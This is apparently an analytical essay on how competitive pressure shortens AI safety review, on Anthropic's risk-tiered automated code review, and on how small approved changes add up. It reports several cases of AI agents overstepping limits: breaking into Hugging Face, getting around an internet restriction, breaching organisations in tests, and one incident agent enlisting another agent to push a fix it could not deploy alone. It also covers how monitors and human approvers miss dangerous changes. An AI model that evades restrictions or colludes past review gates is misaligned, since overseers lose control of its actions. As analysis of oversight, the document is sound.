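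Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. This gives the second team a payoff of almost s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it stays behind. Overtaking is worthwhile whenever e·s is greater than Δ, so the safest level the leader can choose without losing its place is

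s = Δ / e,

or full safety if Δ is at least as large as e. With an invented lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, s is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. It also rises to 80% if the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity doubles to 1, meaning that a team regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can better information about capabilities, because a team that knows how close the race is also knows how much safety it would have to give up to compete. Reports like METR's show competitors something about where a company stands, but regulators and the public need the same information.

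The model exaggerates the pressure by rewarding only the first team to finish for its own work. Several AI companies sell competing products today, and customers may leave one whose product fails. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead spreads the race over a number of development rounds. Safe developers pay an extra cost and move at a speed of 1, while unsafe ones move faster. At a speed of 1.25, an unsafe developer would complete 100 steps in the time a safe one took to complete 80. In this second model, the risk falls only on the developer that takes it, so the model leaves out damage to other people, which matters a great deal for review.

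*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence that people respond to rivals in this way. In the experiment, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but added to a private risk, which could reach 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers concluded that early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind could all lead to unsafe development, and that participants' appetite for risk alone did not explain it. The participants had no safety departments, lawyers or reputation with customers, so the experiment is better evidence of how the pressure works than of how strong it is at a real company.

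### Signs that pressure shortens review

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had been giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous abilities, citing people familiar with the company's testing. Testers of GPT-4 had about six months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

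Either faster reviewers or commercial pressure could explain a shorter test, and an outsider can't tell which from the number of days alone. In the invented example, reviewers who work twice as fast shorten the review from 3.2 days to 2.3 and halve the remaining risk, while a fourfold rise in the cost of delay shortens it further and quadruples the risk. The sources' account makes pressure more likely, but the sources are unnamed and OpenAI disputed their interpretation.

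Written policies are better evidence of motive because companies state in them how competition affects their safety commitments. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped that promise in a new version of its policy and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the result of the two-team race, where only a team with a large enough lead takes full safety precautions.

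Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Zinner quotes its explanation that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". This clause and OpenAI's show that both companies consider their rivals when deciding how cautious to be. Neither clause shows that a particular review ended early because of a competitor, and OpenAI's may never have been used.

The stock market adds further pressure. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after an offering that raised $81 billion. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the company's warning to investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. The warning confirms that Anthropic thinks safety work has a commercial cost. It doesn't show how much the company expects to lose, because companies list every serious risk they can think of in a prospectus,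 partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### Delays that companies accepted

Even so, both companies accepted substantial delays in 2026. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused one type of training for its latest models for two weeks. According to *Path to Astra*, it also kept on hold until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In September, it announced a wider pause after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

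Anthropic said in a post on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

Most of these delays followed a visible failure. In the model's terms, an incident raises a firm's estimate of p₀, L or both, so even a purely self-interested firm should then review for longer. The shelved release is somewhat different because the fault appeared in testing, before customers had access. It is good evidence that a review can still stop a product at a company under heavy pressure. But these cases provide little evidence of how long a firm will wait when nothing has gone wrong.

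In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He warned that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, announced the company's most recent delay, which postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted to protect the model's weights better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is at least six weeks, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory by January.

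Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and planned to add more than 100, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, though safety work is exempt. This wait covers internal use, which a review before public release would miss. New internal models finish training every month or two, so 14 days is a considerable part of the time between them.

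Tech Trenches is sceptical. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see when it begins. The company decides when its safeguards are good enough and which work counts as safety research under the 14-day rule. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products, including new models ten days after the September essay and ten days before the share listing. Tech Trenches suggests that Anthropic's warnings tend to coincide with launches and fundraising, but admits that it can't prove the timing was deliberate.

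The criticism about verification is stronger than the one about motive. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus on 26 October, and as Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the company probably did delay something. Its stated reason is also on record, whereas the claim that the announcement was meant to help the share price rests on timing. That is weak evidence, because Anthropic releases models and raises money so often that almost anything it publishes will fall close to one or the other.

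Anthropic's stock closed 15.9% higher on the day of the November essay, at $106.45, after falling below its $83 offer price the week before, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes. But MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy them. Attentive investors also knew about the delay from the prospectus. There is no sign that investors punished Anthropic for waiting, which is weak evidence that the six-week delay had a smaller commercial cost than the company feared. But its current products were still on sale, and the cost of a late model may not appear until the following year.

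Another of Anthropic's delays probably cost more. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If his own estimate of the loss is roughly right, the company has sometimes accepted much more delay than the simple model would predict from a small financial loss. Anthropic may have put a high value on avoiding damage to others, or thought that a serious misuse of the model would ruin the company. Outsiders can't tell which, because both would lead to the same longer review.

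### Whether slowing down only changes who leads

A common objection to voluntary delay is that another developer will take the lead. If that developer is less careful, the delay may barely postpone the technology and leave it under worse control. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work. With so many developers, the least cautious one may determine the outcome.

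Supporters of racing often call the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would prefer that both go slowly, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes that racing is in a country's own interest, arguing that it sacrifices safety for speed, that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If a rival's pace depends on one's own, slowing down can slow the rival too, and the prisoner's dilemma no longer describes the choice.

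I can't be assumed that rivals will respond in this way, but delay can help even if they don't.

A company that is three months ahead can wait six weeks for review and still be first. In the two-team model, the leader can also be more careful when the second-place team slows down, because the gap widens. The commercial objection to waiting is strongest when companies are level, or when a company waits longer than its lead and a less cautious competitor overtakes it.

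Other critics think Amodei's approach doesn't slow AI development enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, believes that making the risk very low would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. His plan depends on China treating a pause as a reason to negotiate rather than a chance to catch up, and there is little evidence yet of which it would do.

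The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's wider strategy of competing at the front while encouraging other companies to copy its safety practices. He argues that this strategy also encourages them to race, and that a company could set the same example from second place. A company in second place may be able to do so with practices that rivals adopt to attract staff, which is the mechanism Amodei describes. It is less clear that rivals would copy a costly delay from a company they had already overtaken.

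A wait that applies to every company does less commercial harm to each of them, because none falls behind the others while it reviews. This may be why Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to build its successors, but has imposed only 14 days on his own company. That explanation is an inference, because he presents the shorter period as an experiment. An American law would also not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that they are rarely more than six to 12 months behind. A few consecutive 90-day waits could use up most of that lead.

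## Review scaled to risk and shared with machines

A company that can neither read every change nor hold them all back can still choose which ones a person reviews. The best documented attempt to do this comes from the team behind Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude writes about 90% of that product's code and does most of the reviewing. In their post of 15 October 2026, Osmani, Lunt and Wang call whether a human read the code "an imprecise proxy". They prefer to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check should catch it.

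The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, and with no rise in reverts or incidents. The older custom of having a second person read each change required at least two people. The team tracks how many human approvals and comments each pull request receives and how long it waits for a person. It also tracks reverts and incidents, because a rise in either would mean that the time saved on reading was being spent on repairs.

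### The path of a change to Claude Code

Most of the review happens before a pull request exists. Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter (a program that flags suspicious patterns in code) and shows the output. A second agent then reviews the change without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote it. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a detailed summary of the post, reports an unmeasured estimate from Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, that such self-checking makes the final result two to three times better.

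Opening the pull request starts the required automatic tests, which run on every platform the product supports, and any failure blocks the merge. Several Claude agents also search for bugs in parallel, comparing the change with its stated purpose and with the rest of the code. Other agents vote on each suspected bug, and the system posts only the bugs that enough agents accept. It drops remarks about style, ranks the rest by severity and labels any that predate the change. A separate security review looks for vulnerabilities. A finding from either review blocks the merge until somebody fixes it or closes it with a reason. In the version Anthropic sells to customers, findings neither approve nor block a change, according to Anthropic's documentation.

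A classifier, here an AI model that sorts changes by risk, then decides how many people must approve.

| Risk tier | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a switch | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Middle | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and system prompts | One |
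| High | The riskiest code and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can call for human review even when the tier requires none, and some parts of the code always need it. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) mentions billing, the updater and the files that control the automatic tests, and says an agent's approval never counts as a person's. A company has to enforce that rule deliberately because, as Anthropic warns in a course on AI review, the code-hosting service GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the required number.

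Approved changes enter a merge queue, which repeats the checks on the latest shared code with the new change applied. This catches two changes that each pass alone but break the product together, if a test covers the combination. New behaviour usually sits behind a switch, and Anthropic's employees use it first. It then goes to customers on the "latest" release channel, and later to those on "stable". The author and the engineer on duty that week watch for problems, and can turn off the switch without a new release, write a fix or revert the change. After an incident, the team asks which layer should have caught the fault.

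System prompts, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model in every session, fall in the middle tier, so one person must approve a change to them. Although a change affects every user's agent at once, the tests that the approver sees probably matter more than the number of approvers. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic shipped a system prompt with an instruction to keep Claude's text between tool calls to 25 words and its final answers to 100. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Broader tests, in which engineers removed parts of the prompt and measured the effect, then found a 3% drop in two models, and Anthropic reverted the change on 20 April. A second approver would probably have approved the instruction too, since it looks harmless.

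Documentation and instructions are also harder to tell apart in this product than in most. When the AI reviewer keeps finding the same problem, the team edits the instruction files that guide Claude as it writes. Another file, REVIEW.md, describes for the reviewer what matters in a given part of the code. These files all look like documentation, but editing one changes how Claude writes later code or how the reviewer checks it. A sensible classifier would put such edits above the lowest risk tier.

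### What the fall in reverts means

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked either figure.

A lower share doesn't necessarily mean fewer reverts. If N is the number of merged requests and q the share later reverted, there are N·q reverts. With exactly double the volume and exactly 40% off the share, the new number is

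2N × 0.6q = 1.2Nq,

or 20% more than before. For example, 1,000 changes with 5% reverted produce 50 reverts, while 2,000 with 3% reverted produce 60. When volume doubles, the number of reverts falls only if the share falls by more than half. Anthropic's two figures are both minimums, so the actual number could have gone either way. The share is the better measure of how reliable a typical change is, but users and the engineer on duty have to live with the number.

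The share could also fall without any improvement in the code. If agents split a feature into two pull requests instead of one, and the team reverts only one of them, the share is half what it would have been. Agents also make it easier to repair a fault with a new change, and neither that nor turning off a switch counts as a revert. Faults in September's changes had less time to be found before the post appeared in mid-October, unless the team observed each month's changes for the same length of time.

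Even a real improvement might not be due to better review, because the models that write the code also got better over the summer. Still, the share would probably have risen if review had become much worse. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts also fell slightly while human review decreased. Both results suggest that machines can take over much of the reading without an early rise in visible faults, but reverts don't reliably reflect faults that nobody has noticed.

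### How well the machines review

The share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. This is the company's most quoted figure, but it counts comments, not bugs. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, links the rise to a rule that agents must write a proof of each finding, which gave the company more confidence in the findings.

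In March 2026, Anthropic announced that the reviewer found something in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 findings per change. It found something in 31% of changes under 50 lines, averaging 0.5. Large changes therefore had fewer than 7.5 findings per thousand lines, compared with more than 10 for small ones. The rate may be lower in large changes because they contain more routine code or because the reviewer misses more in them. The average review took about 20 minutes and cost customers $15 to $25. At those prices, reviewing 30,000 changes a day would cost $450,000 to $750,000, though Anthropic presumably pays less to run its own model.

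Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong, but more may have been wrong, because an engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it. OpenAI uses a stricter measure. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), engineers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This figure likely understates how many comments were right, because some of the others were probably correct but not worth acting on.

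The two companies also tune their reviewers differently. Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that are real, and recall is the share of real bugs that it finds. OpenAI favours precision so that developers don't learn to ignore the tool. The Claude Code team prioritises catching bugs first and reducing rounds of review second. A reviewer tuned for precision doesn't report findings it is unsure of, which does less harm if a person reads the change afterwards. If no person has to approve the change, it is in effect approved when the reviewer reports nothing.

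Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on past bugs, and reported in June that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. All of those bugs had got past the company's existing checks, including human reviewers, so the result is fair evidence that a machine adds something to human review. It doesn't show that the machine could replace people, because the sample leaves out every bug that people caught in time. The other two thirds would also still have reached users.

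A later bug made Claude Code erase the model's record of its earlier reasoning at every turn, when it should have done so once after an idle period. Anthropic says the change passed several human and automated reviews, the tests and use by its own employees, and that engineers then took more than a week to find the cause. When they reran the automated reviewer on the faulty changes, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant repositories, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) likewise reports that OpenAI's reviewer does much better when it can search the whole repository than when it sees only the change.

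The Claude Code team now tests its AI reviewer every day on a collection of past code changes that caused incidents or needed reverting. Engineers who know the code have confirmed each bug and its location. The team keeps a change to the reviewer's prompt, tools or model only if it raises the score, according to paddo. Most companies assess their human reviewers less rigorously, but the collection contains only bugs that somebody noticed.

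An automated reviewer can also keep an agent busy for too long. In one case, a pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair in a night. About 59% of the places the reviewer flagged were in code present since the first round, so the reviewer was finding old bugs a few at a time. The other 41% were presumably in code the author added later, perhaps while fixing earlier findings. Agents make this worse because they act on every trivial comment, and each fix starts another round.

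The team changed its rules, and the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink.

| Measure | Before the new rules | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that passed within one round of review and repair | 65% | 78% |
| Pull requests that needed five or more rounds | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Average number of reviews before passing | 2.08 | 1.32 |

The number of review rounds would also fall if the reviewer found fewer problems, so the team tracks recall as well. The drop in rounds is a real gain only if recall has not fallen.

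### Whether author and reviewer miss the same faults

The main author and all the automated reviewers in the team's process are Claude. paddo, a programmer who blogs about AI coding, objects that votes by copies of one model aren't independent. In paddo's trials, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model can't see 10% of bugs at all, and each agent that uses it has an even chance of finding any other bug. Then n agents together miss a share of

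0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ.

One agent misses 55% of the bugs, four from the same model miss about 16%, and eight miss just over 10%, but adding more agents never brings the rate below 10%. If four of the eight come from an equally good model with unrelated blind spots, each group of four still misses about 16%, but only about 2% of the bugs get past both groups. Voting on the findings doesn't help with blind spots, because agents can't vote on a bug that none of them has raised.

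paddo's logs offer some real evidence. Over five weeks, models from other companies (Codex, Grok or Gemini) carried out 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of these reviews they found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 they found a serious one, such as a refund that the program counted twice. About a quarter of their findings were wrong. paddo calls the numbers rough. Some changes went through several of the 51 reviews, and the serious bugs came from only about 10 changes. One large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug. Some code also changed between Claude's review and the later one, and Claude's reviews ran at medium effort. A fair test would also compare another company's model with a second review by Claude, since the pull request with 50 rounds shows that the same reviewer can keep finding old bugs. The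 logs are a good reason to run that test, but they don't measure how many faults Claude can't see.

Clinton takes the opposite view but overstates it in saying that several narrowly focused agents "do not share biases and blindspots". Two agents that run on the same weights will still share whatever gaps come from their training. Separate instructions and a fresh context do remove some shared errors, because the reviewer hasn't followed the author's reasoning. techtrenches.dev's *AI Coding Pipeline* describes a case in which a model wrote a security hole that let any user write to any chat by changing an identifier, and a second instance of the same model caught it.

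OpenAI's arrangement raises the same question. OpenAI says its reviewer automatically checks every internal pull request, and according to Trębacz, the reviewer and the code generator are part of the same Codex model. Most companies could cheaply add a second model from a rival provider, but for Anthropic or OpenAI, that could mean showing valuable code to a competitor. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system with up to seven specialised reviewers that isn't tied to one AI provider, so a company without its own models can more easily mix models from different providers.

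### What the remaining approver adds

People have blind spots too, and they get tired. Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran most commands, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, gave them a coding task, and partway through replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one.

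The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier blocked it in 937, or 89%. People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, in which people come to approve requests out of habit.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, in line with their overall rate of 13.6%. They caught six, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

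Anthropic paid for the study, which supported a product decision the company wanted to make. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and had little to lose. Someone reviewing a colleague's code that both will have to maintain has more time and a stronger reason to care. The exact percentages therefore shouldn't carry over to code review, though the decline with repetition probably does to some extent.

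In ordinary use, people rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed and 3% of its individual permission requests. They seem to engage when the question is about what to do and the answer isn't obvious. This is a reason to use risk tiers, which ask people to make fewer and weightier decisions.

Tiers don't remove automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without enough checking. The person who approves a middle-tier change sees it after Claude has tested it, reviewed it and repaired what it found. Serious faults should be rare by then, which makes it easy to stop looking for them. Trębacz warns that developers may rely too much on OpenAI's reviewer, which 80% of them rated positively. Clinton's team tests new AI reviewers by trying to slip malicious changes past them, and at first lets them comment only with human approval. Planting faults for human approvers too would show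 whether they still read what they approve. Clinton says people also check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards riskier changes, and that the log records the reasons for each approval.

A human approver can also stop an agent from getting around its limits. Anthropic has an agent that investigates incidents and may write a fix but can't deploy it. Clinton recalls that after a model upgrade, this agent contacted another Claude agent over the company's chat system and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the change. Neither agent had exceeded its own permissions, but together they could deploy a fix that the first could not deploy alone. More votes by Claude seem unlikely to replace that gate.

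### Who still understands the code

The Claude Code team says that none of its members has or needs a complete mental model of the product, a claim reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). When engineers need to understand part of the code, they ask Claude, which explains the current code in minutes. The team does most of its work in open channels, where colleagues can see what others are building. Under the team's norm, "You land it, you own it", whoever merges a small or medium change normally fixes it if it breaks.

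It is normal that no single engineer understands all of a large program. Claude's explanations on demand also solve the old problem of written documentation going out of date. But at least one person still needs to understand each important part well enough to notice when an explanation is wrong. The explanation comes from the same model that wrote the code, so if Claude has misunderstood what the code does, the mistake may appear in both. Engineers also have to know which part to ask about, which is difficult when something fails in an unfamiliar place.

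The process gives people fewer chances to learn. Osmani (2026) writes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that when a reviewer on the Claude Code team finds a problem, an agent often fixes it before the code's author gets back. This saves an interruption, and Osmani finds it more productive and more enjoyable, but the code's author may never think about the mistake. One Anthropic employee made a related point in the company's June report, saying that the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other created "a little mutual awareness". Asking Claude is faster but doesn't create that awareness.

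Some products start out with no human understanding of their code. OpenAI describes one that its Codex agent began building in August 2025 from an empty repository. Codex even wrote the first version of the file that tells agents how to work in it. Five months later, after roughly 1,500 pull requests, the repository held about a million lines.

None of the team's measures would directly show a loss of understanding. The loss might appear later, as incidents that take longer to diagnose or more changes that only Claude can repair. The ownership rule determines who must fix a fault, but that person may have to learn the code first.

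### Where the limit on automation lies

The range of changes that machines may approve has grown quickly. When Anthropic described its automated reviewer in March 2026, it said approval was "still a human call". By October, Anthropic's code owners could let low-risk changes merge on automated checks alone. Clinton stresses that entire codebases still require strict human approval.

Other companies have gone in the same direction. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* reports that the Fin team at Intercom, a customer-service software company, lets AI approve more than 19% of its pull requests with no human reviewer. On part of its system, the team reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. Agents may have received the easier tasks, which would explain some of that gap. Intercom also observed that all its past outages followed changes that a person had approved.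 This shows that human approval isn't sufficient, but it is weak evidence that AI approval is safer without knowing how many changes people and AI each approved. Clinton cites Intercom's downtime from faulty changes, which fell 35% while deployments doubled. This result is more useful because it measures harm to users, though the company may have made other improvements over the same period.

The Claude Code team says it still lacks a circuit breaker, a control that would automatically require more human approvals when reverts or incidents rise. At present, somebody has to notice the rise on a dashboard and decide to tighten the rules. Some changes already merge without human approval, and the team's engineers rightly want a circuit breaker before they let more do so.

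A circuit breaker would respond only after faults had reached users and somebody had recognised them. It would work best against a sudden run of obvious failures, such as might follow a bad update to the reviewer. It would do less about changes that each pass every check and cause no incident. Because the classifier assigns a tier to one change at a time, a hundred low-risk edits could together alter how the agent behaves without any of them requiring a person's approval.

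## Why a log of approved changes misses what they add up to

Each entry in a review log covers one change. An approval means that a person or a program compared the change with the version it altered and found it acceptable at the time. But customers use the whole system, so it matters to them how far its behaviour has moved from the approved baseline, the last version that somebody assessed as a whole. This total difference is the accumulated change. A log can contain only sensible approvals and still not reveal it. Tallam calls the result compositional drift, in which reasonable updates add up to behaviour that nobody authorised.

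Several things can cause this. They often occur together, but curing one leaves the others in place.

### The reference point moves

Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers and asks a person for confirmation before 95% of destructive actions, such as deleting a database. Each revision lowers that rate by half a percentage point. Before each merge, the company runs the new version through 400 test cases and compares the result with the previous version's.

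The two measured rates will differ a little by chance even if both versions are equally careful. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂ and each version faces n cases, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ].

For rates of 95% and 94.5% with 400 cases each, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points. Under the usual 5% convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.1 points here. Comparing each version with the one before it will therefore usually miss a fall of half a point. If successive changes each lower the rate, comparing each version with the original makes the fall easier to detect, because the losses add up.

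| Revision | True rate | Fall since the previous version | Fall since the original | Fall from the original needed to stand out | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 3.1 points | 5% |
| 7 | 91.5% | 0.5 points | 3.5 points | 3.5 points | About 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.5 points | 5 points | 3.6 points | 77% |
| 20 | 85% | 0.5 points | 10 points | 4.1 points | Over 99% |

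In expectation, the comparison with the original reaches the threshold at the seventh revision. The calculation assumes that the company tests each version on a separate set of 400 cases, drawn at random from the same kinds of situation and scored in the same way, and that the outcomes are independent. It also uses the bell curve as an approximation.

Over 20 revisions of a declining system, the step-by-step comparison has a nearly 60% chance of triggering at least one alarm. But a system that isn't declining would also trigger at least one about 40% of the time, so an engineer who sees an alarm will probably rerun the test, watch it pass and merge the change. The company would need about 31,000 cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a single half-point fall.

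Testing both versions on the same cases reduces the noise, because only the cases on which they differ then matter, but small falls can still be lost in it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this noise while language models rewrote their own instructions. Their values imply that, with 400 shared cases, a difference must reach between 1.7 and 4.4 percentage points to be distinguished from noise. A half-point fall is two cases out of 400, which could easily be luck.

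The example also assumes that every revision moves the rate in the same direction. If each one were equally likely to raise or lower it by half a point, the rate would typically be only about 2.2 points from the original after 20 revisions. The moving reference therefore does most harm when the changes share a direction. Asking for confirmation slows an agent down, so a process that keeps the versions that finish tasks fastest would push the changes in one direction without anyone intending it.

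Statisticians know this problem from drug trials, where they call it bio-creep. A new drug may be approved because it is not much worse than an existing one, and then become the standard for the next. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. The approval rule allowed a new version to be up to 5 points worse on one measure if it was better on another. Each simulated update lowered either sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software identifies) or specificity (the share of healthy ones it clears) by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between them. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the policy compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures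 ended well below their starting levels. Policies that compared each update with every previously approved version prevented this.

Comparing updates only with the original version can also miss a decline, because software can lose everything it gained later and still be as good as the first version. For this reason, the policy that used only this comparison performed worst in another simulation, where the updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten-round stretches of decline and improvement. Comparing with the last approved version gave the best average performance in that simulation. A reference that moves with each approval does little harm while most changes are improvements, which may be why teams rarely notice that it moves.

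### Harmless changes that interact

Suppose one revision adds an employee, Bob, to the group that may use the company's bank accounts, and a separate revision stores the details of a new account in the agent's memory. A reviewer could have good reasons to approve each one. Neither revision alone lets Bob reach the new account, but together they do, even though nobody meant to give him access to it.

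This example comes from *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for real cases in updates from established self-improvement methods. None of the updates was an attack. For each pair of updates, they ran the agent in its original form, with each update alone, and with both. They counted a failure only if the first three runs were safe and the fourth was not.

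| Benchmark | Pairs whose updates were safe alone | Pairs that failed together |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

They also found 18 failures that needed three updates at once, although every single update and every pair among them was safe. The rates vary so much because the researchers chose the pairs differently for each benchmark, so none of them estimates how often a working agent would fail. The lowest rate comes from the broadest set of tasks, and it suggests that most combinations are harmless. But there are a great many combinations. If memory, instructions and tools each hold n separate items, the number of ways to combine items from at least two of the three is

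3n² + n³.

With 10 items in each, that makes 1,300 combinations, and with 20 it makes 9,200. The log meanwhile grows from 30 approvals to 60.

In practice, a company tests the later revision on a system that already contains the earlier one, so its tests could catch the problem, but only if one of them uses both items together. If no test has Bob ask about that particular account, the fault stays hidden until he does.

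Sometimes the harm can't be traced to a particular pair of changes. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let agents write rules for themselves after failures. A program outside the agent's control kept a rule only if trials showed an improvement. Where it could replay old sessions, it also checked that the rule hadn't damaged tasks the agent used to do well. In these replays, 211 of the 383 rejected rules had fixed the failure that prompted them but broken something else. A log that recorded only whether a change achieved its stated purpose would have listed all 211 as successes.

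The rules that passed could still do harm together. In one set of runs, the average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter of the tasks to 70 in the last. The agent's lead over an unmodified copy shrank steadily, from 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1 to a deficit of 0.016. Some rules may have contradicted each other, or the agent may have struggled to attend to so many. The evidence is only suggestive, because this is one of five sets of runs with such data, and three of the others improved over time. If none of the five had a real trend, the chance that at least one would show a trend this strong would be about 10%.

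Training changes can interact in the same way. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, changes that each looked beneficial may together have made ChatGPT flatter its users.

### Changes that leave no readable difference

A reviewer can compare two versions of an instruction file line by line, but can't do that with a model's weights. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) argues that a regulated institution should let agents that process credit applications rewrite only their harness, because a weight update doesn't divide into named changes that a supervisor could examine.

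Suppose a company retrains the server agent on last month's successful sessions. The log can record the date, the training data, the test scores and an identifier for the new weights. If sessions without a confirmation request ended sooner and therefore counted as successes more often, the new version will ask for confirmation less often. No reviewer could find that change by reading the weights.

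Reviewers can read the agent's memory, but its effect is hard to predict. The agent might store 30 accurate notes, each recording that a user disliked being asked to confirm a deletion. None of them is an instruction to stop asking, and a reviewer would have no reason to reject any one of them. Whether they change the agent's behaviour depends on how many the harness retrieves at once and how the model interprets them.

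Tallam puts the gap between what changes and what people can see into symbols. Let z(ℓ, t) be the state of layer ℓ at time t, for the five layers from the base weights to later weight updates. The total drift between two times is

D(t₀, t₁) = Σ α(ℓ) · d(ℓ),

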